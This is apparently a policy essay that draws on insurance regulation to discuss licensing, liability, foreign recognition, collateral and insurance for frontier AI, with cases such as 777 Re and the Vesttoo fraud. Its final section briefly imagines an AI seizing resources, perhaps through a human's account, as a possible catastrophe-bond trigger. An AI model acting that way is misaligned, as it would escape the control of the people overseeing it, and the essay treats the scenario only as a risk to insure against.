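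Apple's record shows that a powerful customer can enforce standards several steps up a supply chain. But Apple has far more money and influence than a hospital, and it can replace one smelter with another fairly easily. Even so, codes of conduct and audits didn't keep out all the illegal gold. If some of the richest companies in the world can't be sure where their gold comes from, a clinic is unlikely to find out whether an AI developer has secured its servers properly.

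Brown wants regulators to require information to flow in both directions along the AI supply chain, so that deployers learn what they need from developers and can report faults back. This is a good idea for problems that deployers can understand and fix, but it is less useful for the biggest dangers. A hospital, for example, wouldn't know how to act on a 200-page report about a model's ability to help make biological weapons.

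### When the customer prefers the less safe model

A deployer might also want fewer safeguards. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, and security checks can make it slower and more expensive. Customers notice these drawbacks every day but may never notice the accidents that safeguards prevent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began because the Pentagon, a very large customer, objected to Anthropic's restrictions. Other customers may also object to restrictions that protect people outside the contract.

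A regulator using an approved list would then face the same problem as the Australian regulators. A software company could sign a contract for an approved model with all its safeguards on, while the developer promised in a side letter to turn some of them off. Both companies would get what they wanted, so neither would have much reason to report the other.

Someone other than the deployer may also choose the model, as Transit's agents chose its reinsurers. A consultant or software company might earn more by recommending one developer's model, and a hospital that takes the advice may not know this. A purchasing rule could require anyone who chooses a model for a client to disclose such payments and to share the penalty if the model isn't on the list. The NAIC's model laws of 1989 are a reasonable precedent for regulating these intermediaries.

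Captives have an even closer equivalent in AI. Google and Amazon use their own models in their products, so the developer and the deployer belong to the same group. Google's office software division will not investigate Google's AI laboratory on behalf of the public. A purchasing rule could still require the group to use only approved models, but an outside evaluator or a regulator would have to do all the checking. Where the customer and the supplier have the same owner, the indirect method loses its main advantage, and a direct licence would be simpler.

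### Whether liability would change this

If the delivery company in the example had to pay for all the harm it caused, its expected loss from the cheaper model would be $10 million, so it would pay $500,000 for the safer one. Courts could get the same result by making the company bear as little as 5% of the harm.

This works only if the company can pay the damages. If everything it owns is worth $20 million, it can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders. Its expected loss is at most $200,000, so it still buys the cheaper model. Liability is therefore a poor deterrent for small deployers, at least for very large harms, even though Hacker and colleagues argued that these companies are easier to regulate because they are too weak to resist. Compulsory insurance could partly solve this problem, but the insurer would need a way to tell safe models from dangerous ones.

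Victims would also have to prove who was responsible. Brown points out that the scale and variety of AI's uses make this harder, since the developer, the software company and the hospital might all have contributed to an accident. Each will blame the others. The more a deployer expects to escape liability, the less it will spend on a safer supplier.

European law now puts more of the burden on producers. The revised Product Liability Directive, which gave EU countries until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for certain harms from defects, even without proof of negligence. The maker of a defective component, which could be an AI model, can be liable too. A hospital that only uses the software usually isn't its manufacturer. This is probably the right choice, because the developer can do much more than the hospital to make a model safe.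 But the rule acts on the developer directly and gives the hospital little added reason to check its suppliers.

### Whether audits would

Audits of deployers look more promising, provided they stick to questions an auditor can answer. The simplest and most useful question is whether the deployer has a complete list of the models it uses. Transit would have failed that test. An auditor could check a hospital's list against its invoices and network records.

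Wolf recommended that insurers have independent audits every year and that their managers report regularly on their own controls. He doubted that examinations every three to five years were frequent enough, since companies could change completely in between. An AI supplier can replace a model overnight, so even yearly audits of deployers would need some unannounced checks in between, probably beginning with the places where a bad model could do the most harm.

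Auditors also miss problems. Arthur Andersen completed a routine audit of HIH in July 2000 and concluded that the company was healthy, according to the Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*. HIH collapsed eight months later. Redman and Scudellari describe a study of failed American insurers that looked for formal opinions on whether their reserves were adequate. The conclusions of only nine opinions were available, and five of those expressed no reservations. Nine cases are too few to judge the profession as a whole, but they show that an insurer with a clean report can still fail.

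The insurance cases count less against direct licensing than against indirect licensing, although licensed companies failed or deceived their regulators in every one of them. State regulators in the 1980s had about 3,800 property and casualty insurers to watch, and many departments lacked the staff to do it. An agency that licensed frontier developers would have only a handful to watch and could keep examiners at each of them all year. A regulator who had to check every deployer would be in a much worse position than the one who missed the problems at Transit. A purchasing rule should therefore require deployers only to keep honest records of the models they use, which they can do well, and leave someone else to judge whether those models are safe.

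## Whether a foreign approval can be trusted

A country like Kenya would rely mostly on people abroad to judge whether a model is safe, so its approved list would be only as reliable as the foreign regulators behind it. American insurance regulators face the same problem with foreign reinsurers. They have a written procedure for deciding which countries' supervision to accept, and other governments could copy much of it.

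### How American regulators assess a country

A reinsurer's home country must become a "qualified jurisdiction" before the reinsurer can post reduced collateral, and a "reciprocal jurisdiction" before it can post none. The NAIC's draft *Process for Evaluating Qualified and Reciprocal Jurisdictions* (2019) sets out the steps.

The assessment begins with public documents, especially the International Monetary Fund's latest review of the country's financial supervision. The country then fills in the gaps, in English. The NAIC looks at seven subjects:

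- the country's laws
- how its supervisors work in practice
- how it treats American reinsurers
- whether it shares information
- how well its own reinsurers have paid
- whether its courts enforce American judgments
- its rules on "solvent schemes", which let a solvent insurer settle its old liabilities early

The NAIC can ask to visit and interview the supervisors, but it doesn't have to. It pays for the assessment and normally avoids confidential information about individual companies. Starting from the IMF's work saves a lot of effort, but nobody publishes comparable reviews of AI regulators.

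A country can qualify without copying American law, but the NAIC must "reasonably conclude" that its supervision is effective enough to justify lower collateral. The condition about court judgments is stricter. In New Jersey, for example, a country cannot qualify if the state's commissioner finds that it doesn't enforce American judgments adequately and promptly. This makes sense because a judgment against a foreign reinsurer is worth little if the courts where the reinsurer keeps its money won't enforce it.

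The country sees the NAIC's preliminary findings and can respond before a working group of state regulators votes. The group publishes a summary for comment, and the NAIC's full membership makes the final decision. The detailed report stays confidential, which probably makes supervisors more candid but prevents outsiders from checking whether the NAIC was too generous. States can depart from the NAIC's list if they document their reasons.

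To become a reciprocal jurisdiction, a qualified country has to make five promises, which its chief supervisor can make in a single letter. It must give its insurers the same credit for buying from American reinsurers as American insurers get for buying from its reinsurers. It can't require American reinsurers to open a local office, and it must leave the worldwide supervision of American insurance groups to American regulators. It must also share information and confirm every year that its reinsurers still meet the financial conditions. The first three mainly help American companies compete abroad, and only the last two do much to protect American policyholders.

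The NAIC (2024) lists a different solvency test for each of the three countries it has accepted through its own process. Bermuda's reinsurers need 100% of Bermuda's "enhanced capital requirement", Swiss ones need 100% on the Swiss Solvency Test, and Japanese ones need a "solvency margin ratio" of 200%. The NAIC therefore has to understand how each test works. It also accepts Bermuda's supervision only for certain classes of insurer. A country that approved AI developers could also limit what it accepts, for example by trusting a foreign regulator's tests for hacking but not its tests for medical advice.

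### The agreements with the EU and the UK

Most of the accepted countries never went through this process. The federal government accepted the European Union's supervision as a whole in the 2017 agreement, and the NAIC must put every EU member on its list of reciprocal jurisdictions. Of those members, only France, Germany and Ireland had passed the NAIC's own assessment. A well-funded reinsurer from Bulgaria can now qualify on the same terms as one from Germany, although American regulators have never assessed Bulgaria's supervisors separately.

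The justification is that EU countries share one set of insurance rules. In the text that Lew and Froman (2017) sent to Congress, the United States and the European Union affirm that these rules and the agreement's own conditions together protect American policyholders well enough. Under the agreement, an insurance group's home supervisor oversees the whole group worldwide, while the host supervisor can still supervise the part in its own territory. The European Union's published text of the agreement also sets up a joint committee and includes an article on termination and "mandatory consultation". The 2018 agreement with the United Kingdom kept similar arrangements in place after Brexit.

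### Review and withdrawal

Accepted countries must tell the NAIC about any important change to their supervision, and the NAIC reviews each country every year. The 2019 draft seems to drop an earlier requirement for a full re-evaluation every five years, but Mondaq's *The Cayman Islands’ Path To Qualified Jurisdiction Status* describes both the annual and the five-year reviews as still in force. If a country falls short, the NAIC can put its status on probation, suspend it or revoke it, and must tell the country why.

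The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has never revoked a jurisdiction's qualified status. According to The Royal Gazette (2026), its list of qualified jurisdictions has had the same seven members since 2015: Bermuda, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026) reports that an NAIC working group reapproved all seven in October 2025. NAIC staff are monitoring rule changes under way in Bermuda, Japan and the United Kingdom.

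All seven may have deserved to stay on the list. But removing Bermuda would also hurt the many American insurers that buy reinsurance there, so the NAIC might hesitate even if it had good grounds. Nobody will know how credible the threat of removal is until a country gives the NAIC a serious reason to carry it out.

Getting onto the list is slow. A November 2021 agenda included an update on South Korea's application (NAIC, 2021), and in August 2026 South Korea was applying alongside Guernsey and the Cayman Islands, according to Mondaq's *The Cayman Islands Makes Its Mark At The NAIC*. Cayman's premier expects its application to take 16 to 18 months. This pace may be acceptable for reinsurance, but an AI developer could release several new models in that time. Approving a country at least covers models that its regulator examines later, so the host wouldn't have to start again with each release.

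### How the European Union decides

The EU has a similar procedure but decides alone. Under Solvency II, the EU's insurance rulebook, the European Commission can declare another country's supervision of reinsurers "equivalent". European insurers can then treat a reinsurer from that country like a European one. The Commission gave Switzerland and Bermuda this status without a time limit, although Bermuda's excludes captives. Japan's was temporary. The United States never received it for reinsurance, which is one reason American reinsurers wanted the 2017 agreement.

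Having similar rules is not enough for a country to be declared equivalent. When the United Kingdom left the single market at the end of 2020, it still had the EU's insurance rules in its law, but the Commission had not declared it equivalent. The Commission had a fair reason to be cautious, because the British government planned to change the rules. Withholding equivalence also gave the Commission leverage over the United Kingdom at the time.

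The EU has been more willing than the NAIC to withdraw recognition, at least in other parts of finance. In 2019 it ended its recognition of the rules on credit rating agencies in five countries, including Canada and Australia, because they hadn't matched stricter European requirements. The same year it let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over Switzerland's wider relationship with the EU. The first decision was a good use of this power, but foreign companies fear decisions like the second, because nothing had gone wrong at the exchanges.

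Kenya could copy the European method more easily than the American agreements, because it could recognise foreign regulators without having anything to trade. If Kenya wanted developers to rely on its decisions, it should say in advance what would make it withdraw recognition.

### When trust went wrong

John Dingell's subcommittee, which had investigated Transit and Mission, warned in its 1994 report *Wishful Thinking* against assuming that other countries' supervisors would keep insurers sound. The worry is strongest for offshore centres. A small island can gain fees and jobs from insurers whose policyholders all live elsewhere, and if one of these insurers fails, few local voters lose anything.

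Bermuda has a much better reputation than most offshore centres, but the failure of 777 Re shows that problems can occur there too. 777 Re was a Bermuda reinsurer owned by the investment firm 777 Partners. It reinsured annuities, contracts that pay an income in return for money up front, for American life insurers in the A-CAP group. It invested much of the money in businesses connected with 777 Partners. When those businesses got into trouble, the investments backing the annuities were in doubt.

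A.M. Best cut 777 Re's rating in early 2024, and Bermuda's regulator later cancelled the company's registration. The A-CAP insurers took back their annuities, along with investments tied to 777 Partners. Regulators in Utah and South Carolina then moved to stop the insurers from selling new policies, and A-CAP contested this.

Bermuda was on both of the NAIC's lists throughout. Each reinsurer still has to qualify separately for an exemption from collateral, so 777 Re's failure isn't a direct test of the zero-collateral category. But it shows that a respected home supervisor can let a reinsurer invest heavily in its owner's businesses until it is too late to protect the reinsurer's customers abroad. The American regulators could also have looked harder at what backed the annuities, since they supervised the insurers that had sold them.

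### Annuities moved offshore

American regulators now worry about many more deals of this kind, mostly in countries they have not accepted as reciprocal jurisdictions. Life insurers have been passing annuities, and the investments behind them, to offshore reinsurers. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Advances Development Of A New RBC Charge For Cessions To Reinsurers* (2026) reports that the credit that insurers took for reinsurance in these countries rose from $60 billion to $135 billion in six years. More than 99% of these deals in 2025 were with reinsurers in the Cayman Islands and Barbados.

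Suppose an insurer has promised annuities worth $1 billion. It holds $1 billion in reserves and another $50 million of capital in case the reserves fall short. Passing the annuities and the reserves to a Cayman reinsurer frees the $50 million for other uses. If the reinsurer fails, the insurer has to take back the annuities. Even if the reserves have kept their value, the insurer must find the $50 million again, probably when other insurers are also short of money.

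The NAIC first tried to get better information. Under a guideline it adopted in August 2025, insurers must report whether the assets behind such deals are enough to pay future claims. The first reports came from 80 life insurers. According to the NAIC's *Reinsurance (E) Task Force* (2026), many blocks of annuities were backed by lower reserves after the move. The companies mostly said this was because they expected higher investment returns, or expected customers to use their options less efficiently than American reserve rules assume. Other deals kept the full American reserve but had little or no extra money behind it. The reviews are at an early stage, and the regulators have drawn no firm conclusions. They still want to verify the offshore reinsurers' balance sheets and see what assets they hold, which suggests they knew little about these reinsurers while the business more than doubled.

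The guideline only requires disclosure. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC committee unanimously passes reinsurance asset-testing guideline* reports that this limit was a concession to the industry and that the NAIC planned no coordinated action if the results were bad.

The NAIC's next proposal is tougher. From the end of 2027, a life insurer would need more capital if it passed business to a reinsurer outside the reciprocal jurisdictions. The charge would be 3.8% after tax, or $38 million for the insurer in the example. Extra collateral of good enough quality would reduce the charge dollar for dollar, so $20 million of collateral would cut it to about $18 million. The calculation is deliberately cautious because it assumes the insurer will certainly have to take the business back. Cayman's reinsurance industry has urged the NAIC to reconsider (Kent, 2026, *Cayman reinsurers challenge NAIC over proposed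 capital rules*). The proposal is open for comment until 15 December.

The charge gives regulators an option between accepting a country and refusing it, and it again works through the American customer. It also makes acceptance more valuable. Only reciprocal status would exempt Cayman from the charge, so Cayman has a strong reason to keep improving its supervision after it is approved as a qualified jurisdiction. But because the charge depends on where a reinsurer is based, it will miss bad reinsurers in accepted countries. It would not apply to reinsurers in Bermuda, for example, where 777 Re was based.

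The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, has relied more on limits. Since 2024 it has expected life insurers to cap how much of this business, which it calls funded reinsurance, they place with any one reinsurer. Insurers must also plan how they would take the business back, including from several similar reinsurers at once. In its 2025 stress test, the regulator required insurers to model losing their most important funded reinsurer. These rules protect an insurer even if its regulator has misjudged a foreign supervisor, so they are a useful addition to any list of approved countries.

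In 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose members come from most of the world's insurance markets, published a paper on these changes in life insurance. The paper cited differences between countries' reserve and capital rules as one reason insurers move business across borders. Supervisors have been slow to remove those differences, but more of them are now responding to the effects. Beinsure's *Insurance Regulators Tighten Reinsurance Capital, ILS and Risk Transfer Rules* (2026) describes regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan as strengthening their oversight of this business.

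### What recognition needs

The insurance record suggests that a host regulator needs four things before it can safely rely on a foreign approval.

A regulator that relies on a foreign approval needs a common measure, or at least several measures it knows how to compare. The NAIC can accept Swiss and Japanese solvency tests because both measure an insurer's strength in money. When measures differ and nobody corrects for the difference, business tends to move to wherever the same promise needs less money behind it, as happened with the offshore annuities. AI still lacks a common measure. If one government's testers report that a model "poses low risk" of helping someone make a weapon, another government can't tell whether the model would have passed its own tests.

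It also needs information about individual companies. The NAIC requires each accepted country to agree to share this information, and a "lead state" can pass it on to the other states. Florida is the lead state for Bermuda, California for Japan and Missouri for Switzerland. But the agreement works only if the home supervisor has collected the information and the host knows what to ask for. American regulators had such an agreement with Bermuda, and it did not stop 777 Re's troubles from reaching American insurers.

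The home regulator must have a reason to protect foreigners. That reason may be stronger in AI than in offshore reinsurance. Most of a Cayman reinsurer's risk comes from abroad, but American developers sell largely the same models to Americans and Kenyans. An American regulator that protected Americans would therefore often protect Kenyans too. It would have less reason to care about faults that appear only in Swahili, or about a version that a developer sold only abroad.

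Governments may also want models that are dangerous to foreigners. The NSA, which would review models under Gottheimer's bill, is good at testing for hacking ability because it spies on other countries' computers. It would want to keep a dangerous model away from America's enemies, but it might be less willing to tell Kenya what the model could do. Kenya could reasonably treat the NSA's approval as evidence that a model wasn't an immediate danger to the United States, and look for other evidence about dangers to Kenya.

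Finally, the host must be able to withdraw its trust. The NAIC can impose probation, suspension or revocation, which is better than having a single drastic penalty, and the proposed capital charge would add a milder option. Even so, the NAIC has kept the same seven countries on its list for more than a decade. An approved list for AI might work better if each foreign approval expired after a year or two unless the host renewed it. The regulator would then have to decide each time, and could let recognition lapse without publicly accusing an ally of failure.

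### What governments have agreed about AI

None of the main international arrangements on AI yet lets one government's approval of a frontier model replace another's.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Does it recognise an approval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 39 (2024) | Foreign bodies may assess AI systems for the EU if their country has an agreement with it | Partly: it accepts foreign assessors, who apply EU rules |
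| Pre-release testing by Britain's AI Security Institute | Developers may share models before release | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September 2026) | Leaders call for mandatory testing, common standards and perhaps a new international body | No |
| Renewed UK-Canada partnership (October 2026) | Joint work on standards, information and testing methods | No, but it aims for standards that would help recognise security practices |
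| Paris Declaration (9 November 2026) | A common evaluation framework, published results and incident reporting | No |

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to accepting a foreign approval. The Act requires some "high-risk" systems, such as certain AI in medical devices, to pass an assessment by an approved outside body before sale. If the EU had an agreement with Canada, a Canadian body could carry out this assessment, provided it met the EU's requirements for such bodies or an equivalent standard. The Canadian body would apply European law, so the Canadian government's own approval would not count. Article 39 also does not cover the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which are the ones that apply to frontier developers.

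This design is still promising because the EU would have to trust only a particular body's competence and honesty, and could keep its own standard. Kenya could do the same by accepting evaluators in London or Toronto and telling them what to test.

Britain's experience suggests that a host can easily lose access to information. The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and had reversed that decision by 11 October (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, so the story rests on one newspaper's reporting.

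If it is accurate, the American government could interrupt a close ally's testing just by asking. Britain's institute is one of the best in the world at this work, and it still depended on Washington's goodwill. Kenya would be in a weaker position. The reversal is good news, but this administration or the next could change its mind again. Washington also has stronger tools than a request, as the export-control letter to Anthropic in June showed.

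The British and Canadian governments have the most practical plan for recognition. In the text published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they promise to work on "interoperable standards" that would enable recognition of suitable AI security practices. They also promise to share more information, including through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports, and to explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. Recognising a security practice, such as a way of protecting a model from theft, is a smaller step than recognising an approved model, but it is a sensible place to start because two governments can compare security practices more easily than judgements about a model's overall safety. However, neither government licenses frontier developers, so neither currently has an approval for the other to recognise.

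The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as participants nine countries, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They commit to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A country could use this wording to adopt another country's standards, but nothing obliges it to accept another country's decisions.

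The most useful promise for a small country is to publish evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public collection. This could eventually provide the common measure that AI lacks, but the promise covers only "non-sensitive" findings. Governments are most likely to keep secret the results Kenya most needs, about a model's ability to attack computers or help make weapons. Kenya would need a confidentiality agreement to see those, like the ones American states have with Bermuda.

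BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, and that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The American government's absence matters more than any company's. OpenAI and Anthropic can promise to cooperate with outside evaluators, but the British case suggests that they may stop if Washington asks them to.

The September call goes further. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before release. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make trusted evaluation available to countries in every region. They suggest that members of the United Nations consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. Such a body could grow into something like the certification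 of countries that Trager and colleagues proposed. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the call lacks the support of the governments with the most influence over frontier developers.

A small country that wanted an approved list before these arrangements matured could rely on private evaluators and also require developers to send it any report they give their home regulator, with secrets removed where the law requires. If a home government forbade sharing even the redacted reports, the country would have to decide whether it could rely on the remaining evidence. It could still list the model for low-risk uses while it looked for better evidence.

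## Collateral and insurance as substitutes for inspection

A country that can't get a foreign regulator's reports could ask developers for money instead, as American states did for decades with foreign reinsurers.

### A debt of known size

Collateral suits reinsurance because both sides can estimate what the reinsurer will owe. If an insurer passes on $40 million of expected claims, $40 million of collateral is roughly enough, and the reinsurer can add more if the estimate rises. Collateral can also fully compensate an unpaid insurer, because the insurer's loss is purely financial.

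Somebody still has to check the collateral. The NAIC keeps a list of banks whose letters of credit count as collateral, and it removed Silicon Valley Bank on 11 March 2023, the day after the bank failed, according to HSF Kramer (2023). This is a small example of accredited procurement, because insurers get credit only for letters from approved banks. But the list shows only that a bank is sound, not that it issued a particular letter.

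### Vesttoo

Vesttoo was an Israeli company whose online platform matched insurers who wanted reinsurance with investors willing to take the risk. The investors were supposed to provide standby letters of credit as collateral. Coverager's *Vesttoo identifies fraud participants* quotes the company's bankruptcy report, which counts 65 deals since 2020 with $3.9 billion of collateral. A single investor, Yu Po, accounted for 79% of that. Letters worth $2.81 billion carried the name of China Construction Bank, and most of the others named Standard Chartered and Santander. The banks have confirmed that the vast majority of the letters were fraudulent.

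The fraud came out in 2023, when companies tried to use the letters. According to a later lawsuit by Vesttoo's creditors, some of the deals backed insurance for lenders who had accepted start-ups' intellectual property as security. The start-ups defaulted, the property was worth a fraction of its valuation, and the insurers and reinsurers tried to collect on the letters of credit. ICC reported that China Construction Bank told one of the companies it had not issued the letters.

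The Standard's *Former CCB Asia manager jailed for four years over US$470,000 crypto bribe* describes how the forgers passed the checks that people did make. Lam Chun-yin served individual customers at the bank's Hong Kong subsidiary and had no authority to issue letters of credit. The conspirators presented him as the bank's contact for these letters, and he confirmed fakes worth more than $1.6 billion in return for $470,000 in cryptocurrency. The creditors allege that the conspirators also used his real bank email address. Anyone who wrote to the contact named in the documents would have received a reassuring reply from inside the bank.

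An insurer could easily have checked whether the letter was real by looking up the bank's number itself and asking another department. It could also have insisted on receiving the letter through Swift, the secure messaging system that banks use. An article reprinted in ProgramBusiness' *Israeli AI Startup Vesttoo Sparks a Global Insurance Scandal* asks why none of the well-paid lawyers and auditors who vetted the deals apparently thought of calling the bank.

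One reason may be that each company could assume another had done it. Clear Blue, an American insurer, said it had bought its reinsurance through White Rock, a Bermuda company in the Aon insurance brokerage group, and that Bermuda law made White Rock responsible for providing proper collateral. White Rock has sued the bank, saying it too believed the letters were genuine. The creditors accuse Aon of ignoring warning signs while it collected tens of millions in fees. Aon replied that it was one of the fraud's biggest victims and that Vesttoo's executives had deliberately misled it, according to Artemis' *Vesttoo bankruptcy creditors sue Aon and China Construction Bank for fraudulent conduct*.

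Vesttoo filed for bankruptcy in August 2023. Its creditors claimed $4.8 billion, of which about $2.8 billion was allowable. Artemis reported that they could expect between $77 million and $88 million, or about three cents per allowable dollar, though lawsuits might add a little. Homeowners of America, a Texas insurer, had relied on a $300 million letter of credit that proved worthless, and its parent company put the loss in the tens of millions (Insurance Journal covered its suit against the bank in 2024). Clear Blue said the premiums it had kept were more than enough to pay claims. In September 2026 a Hong Kong judge jailed Lam for four years and ordered him to repay about HK$3.7 million. Suits over who else should pay continue, including a dispute over whether a foreign bank must answer in American courts for its employees' actions, according to Clark Hill.

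If an ordinary reinsurer provides a faulty letter of credit, the insurer can still claim against the reinsurer's own capital. In the Vesttoo deals, there was probably little other capital to claim against. Artemis questioned whether Yu Po was a real investor, because Vesttoo had paid it $7.88 million, some of it into accounts linked to a Vesttoo employee's business. Collateral had made it seem unnecessary to ask who the investors were. Checking a letter of credit is far easier than inspecting a reinsurer, but it is the one check that a regulator relying on collateral must ensure is done.

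### Asking AI developers for collateral

Collateral from AI developers could work fairly well for ordinary harms. Kenya could require each developer on its approved list to keep $50 million in a Kenyan bank, so that a patient harmed by a faulty model wouldn't have to pursue a company in California. Payment would be slower than in reinsurance. A reinsurer's debt follows from a contract, so a bank can pay on demand under a letter of credit, but a Kenyan court would first have to decide whether the model caused the harm and how much compensation was due.

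Nobody knows how much collateral to require for very large harms. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. Reinsurers reportedly paid around 0.5% a year for letters of credit. At that price, a developer would pay $50 million a year to guarantee $10 billion and $80 billion a year to guarantee $16 trillion, though no bank could honour a guarantee that large.

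Liability insurance is cheaper for the developer than posting collateral, because the developer pays only a premium and the insurer pays claims after an accident. A government could make this insurance compulsory, as almost every American state does for drivers, but insurers don't want to sell much of it.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Most existing business policies were written before generative AI became common, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) predicts that AI exclusions will become much more common at the next renewals. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state commissioners had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests by April. An approval only gives the insurer the option to exclude AI, so these figures don't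 show how many businesses have already lost their cover.

A few specialists are moving the other way. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their use of AI. The largest of these policies pay out only $25 million to $50 million.

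Frontier developers have trouble getting insurance too. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to settle a copyright case for $1.5 billion and is paying from its own funds. The table compares these sums with some large losses and with two other schemes discussed below.

| Sum | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Largest specialist AI policies | $25m to $50m |
| OpenAI's reported cover | About $300m |
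| First AI catastrophe bonds, all developers together (Reti and Weil's estimate) | $350m to $500m |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5bn |
| NotPetya, worldwide cost | About $10bn |
| American nuclear liability scheme | About $16bn |
| Coronavirus pandemic, cost to the United States | About $16tn |

CSIS thinks the most basic problem is a lack of information. An insurer can't see which models a business uses, what it uses them for or whether its safety controls exist, so it can't tell a careful customer from a careless one. Deployers know equally little about the developers whose models they use.

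Exclusions could still have a large effect. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all the major oil ports required the insurance, so most shipowners stopped taking the cargo, and Iran's exports fell sharply. A hospital that couldn't get insurance for its use of an AI model might likewise stop using the model. But insurers that exclude all AI would push the hospital away from safe models as well as dangerous ones.

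### What money cannot repair

No court can make a developer pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue if AI wiped out humanity. Noema describes an AI system that kills a million people, where any compensation award would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. At $10 million a life, which is less than the value US transport officials use when they assess safety rules, the damages would be $10 trillion.

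Insurance raises the amount at stake, but only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a developer has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its insurer covers up to $1 billion. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. The insurer would spend $500,000 a year on inspections that removed the risk, but not $5 million, even though society would gain 200 times that amount.

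The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts could get around this by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that might easily have gone much worse, so that developers pay for the risk while they still have money. This could help with dangers that cause smaller harms first, but not with a catastrophe that comes without warning.

Compulsory insurance is most useful before an accident happens. If a developer can't operate without cover, an insurer can demand tests and better security before providing it, which makes the insurer something like a licensing authority.

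### Pools and the nuclear precedent

Since no single insurer would cover the worst harms, several proposals divide the losses among different parties. In the working paper *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) suggests three tiers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rarest and largest losses. Stetler presents this as a way to avoid licensing schemes that depend on predicting which models will be dangerous.

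Federal reinsurance might not remain an alternative to licensing for long. Stetler proposes eligibility criteria for it that would change over time. If insurance were compulsory and no insurer would sell it without federal reinsurance, a developer that failed the criteria could not operate. The government would then be making much the same decision as a licensing authority.

Governments also tend to charge too little for insurance. The federal flood insurance programme still owes the Treasury more than $20 billion, even though Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. Many of its customers have paid less than their risk justified, which encouraged building in places that flood. A developer with cheap federal cover might likewise take more risks. The terrorism programme has a better reputation, but it has never paid a claim. Insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after paying $32.5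 billion for the attacks of September 2001, and construction projects stalled because lenders required it. Congress promised in 2002 to share future losses, and insurers came back.

The closest precedent is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large American reactor must buy the most private liability insurance available, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor. With surcharges, this makes about $16 billion available. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

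In a 2024 workshop paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposed similar rules for frontier AI. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, for a defined class of catastrophic accidents and near misses, whether or not it had been negligent, and would have to insure against them. Making one company liable stops the developer, the cloud host and the deployer from blaming each other, and victims wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a model that nobody fully understands.

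The mutual guarantee would be harder to copy. About 95 reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Five developers would have to promise about $3 billion each to raise the same amount. They might also all run short of money at once, because one company's disaster could make investors abandon them all.

Trout credits insurers with part of the nuclear industry's improvement. They inspect plants, rate their safety and model the risks, and critical safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%. The government also licenses every reactor and keeps its own inspectors at the plants, so the nuclear record supports adding insurance to a licence but is poor evidence that insurance could replace one.

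The financial side has also had little testing. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, cost the insurers about $71 million.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already sell some of their hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil (2026) propose the same for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Investors would pay cash into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly fee. If a defined disaster happened, the money would go towards compensation. Otherwise, the investors would get it back. Because the cash would be there from the start, this arrangement would avoid the main weakness of the Vesttoo deals.

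Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want another 8% to 12% for taking an unfamiliar risk, so the annual fee would be 10% to 14% of the cover. If five developers paid $10 million a year each, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is about $70 million to $100 million per developer, at most about a third of what OpenAI reportedly has already. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if governments made the bonds a condition of a licence.

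Developers with worse scores on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", based on independent safety assessments, would pay a higher fee. This resembles the collateral scale for reinsurers, and it has the same problem in AI, where there is no agreed way to measure safety. Investors in hurricane bonds can use more than a century of weather records, but the 2% for AI, on which the fee depends, is only a guess.

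Defining a disaster is also difficult. A court judgment would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but control is hard to define. One reader asked what would happen if the AI used an account in a human's name. Another pointed out that after the worst catastrophes there might be no courts and nobody to measure anything.

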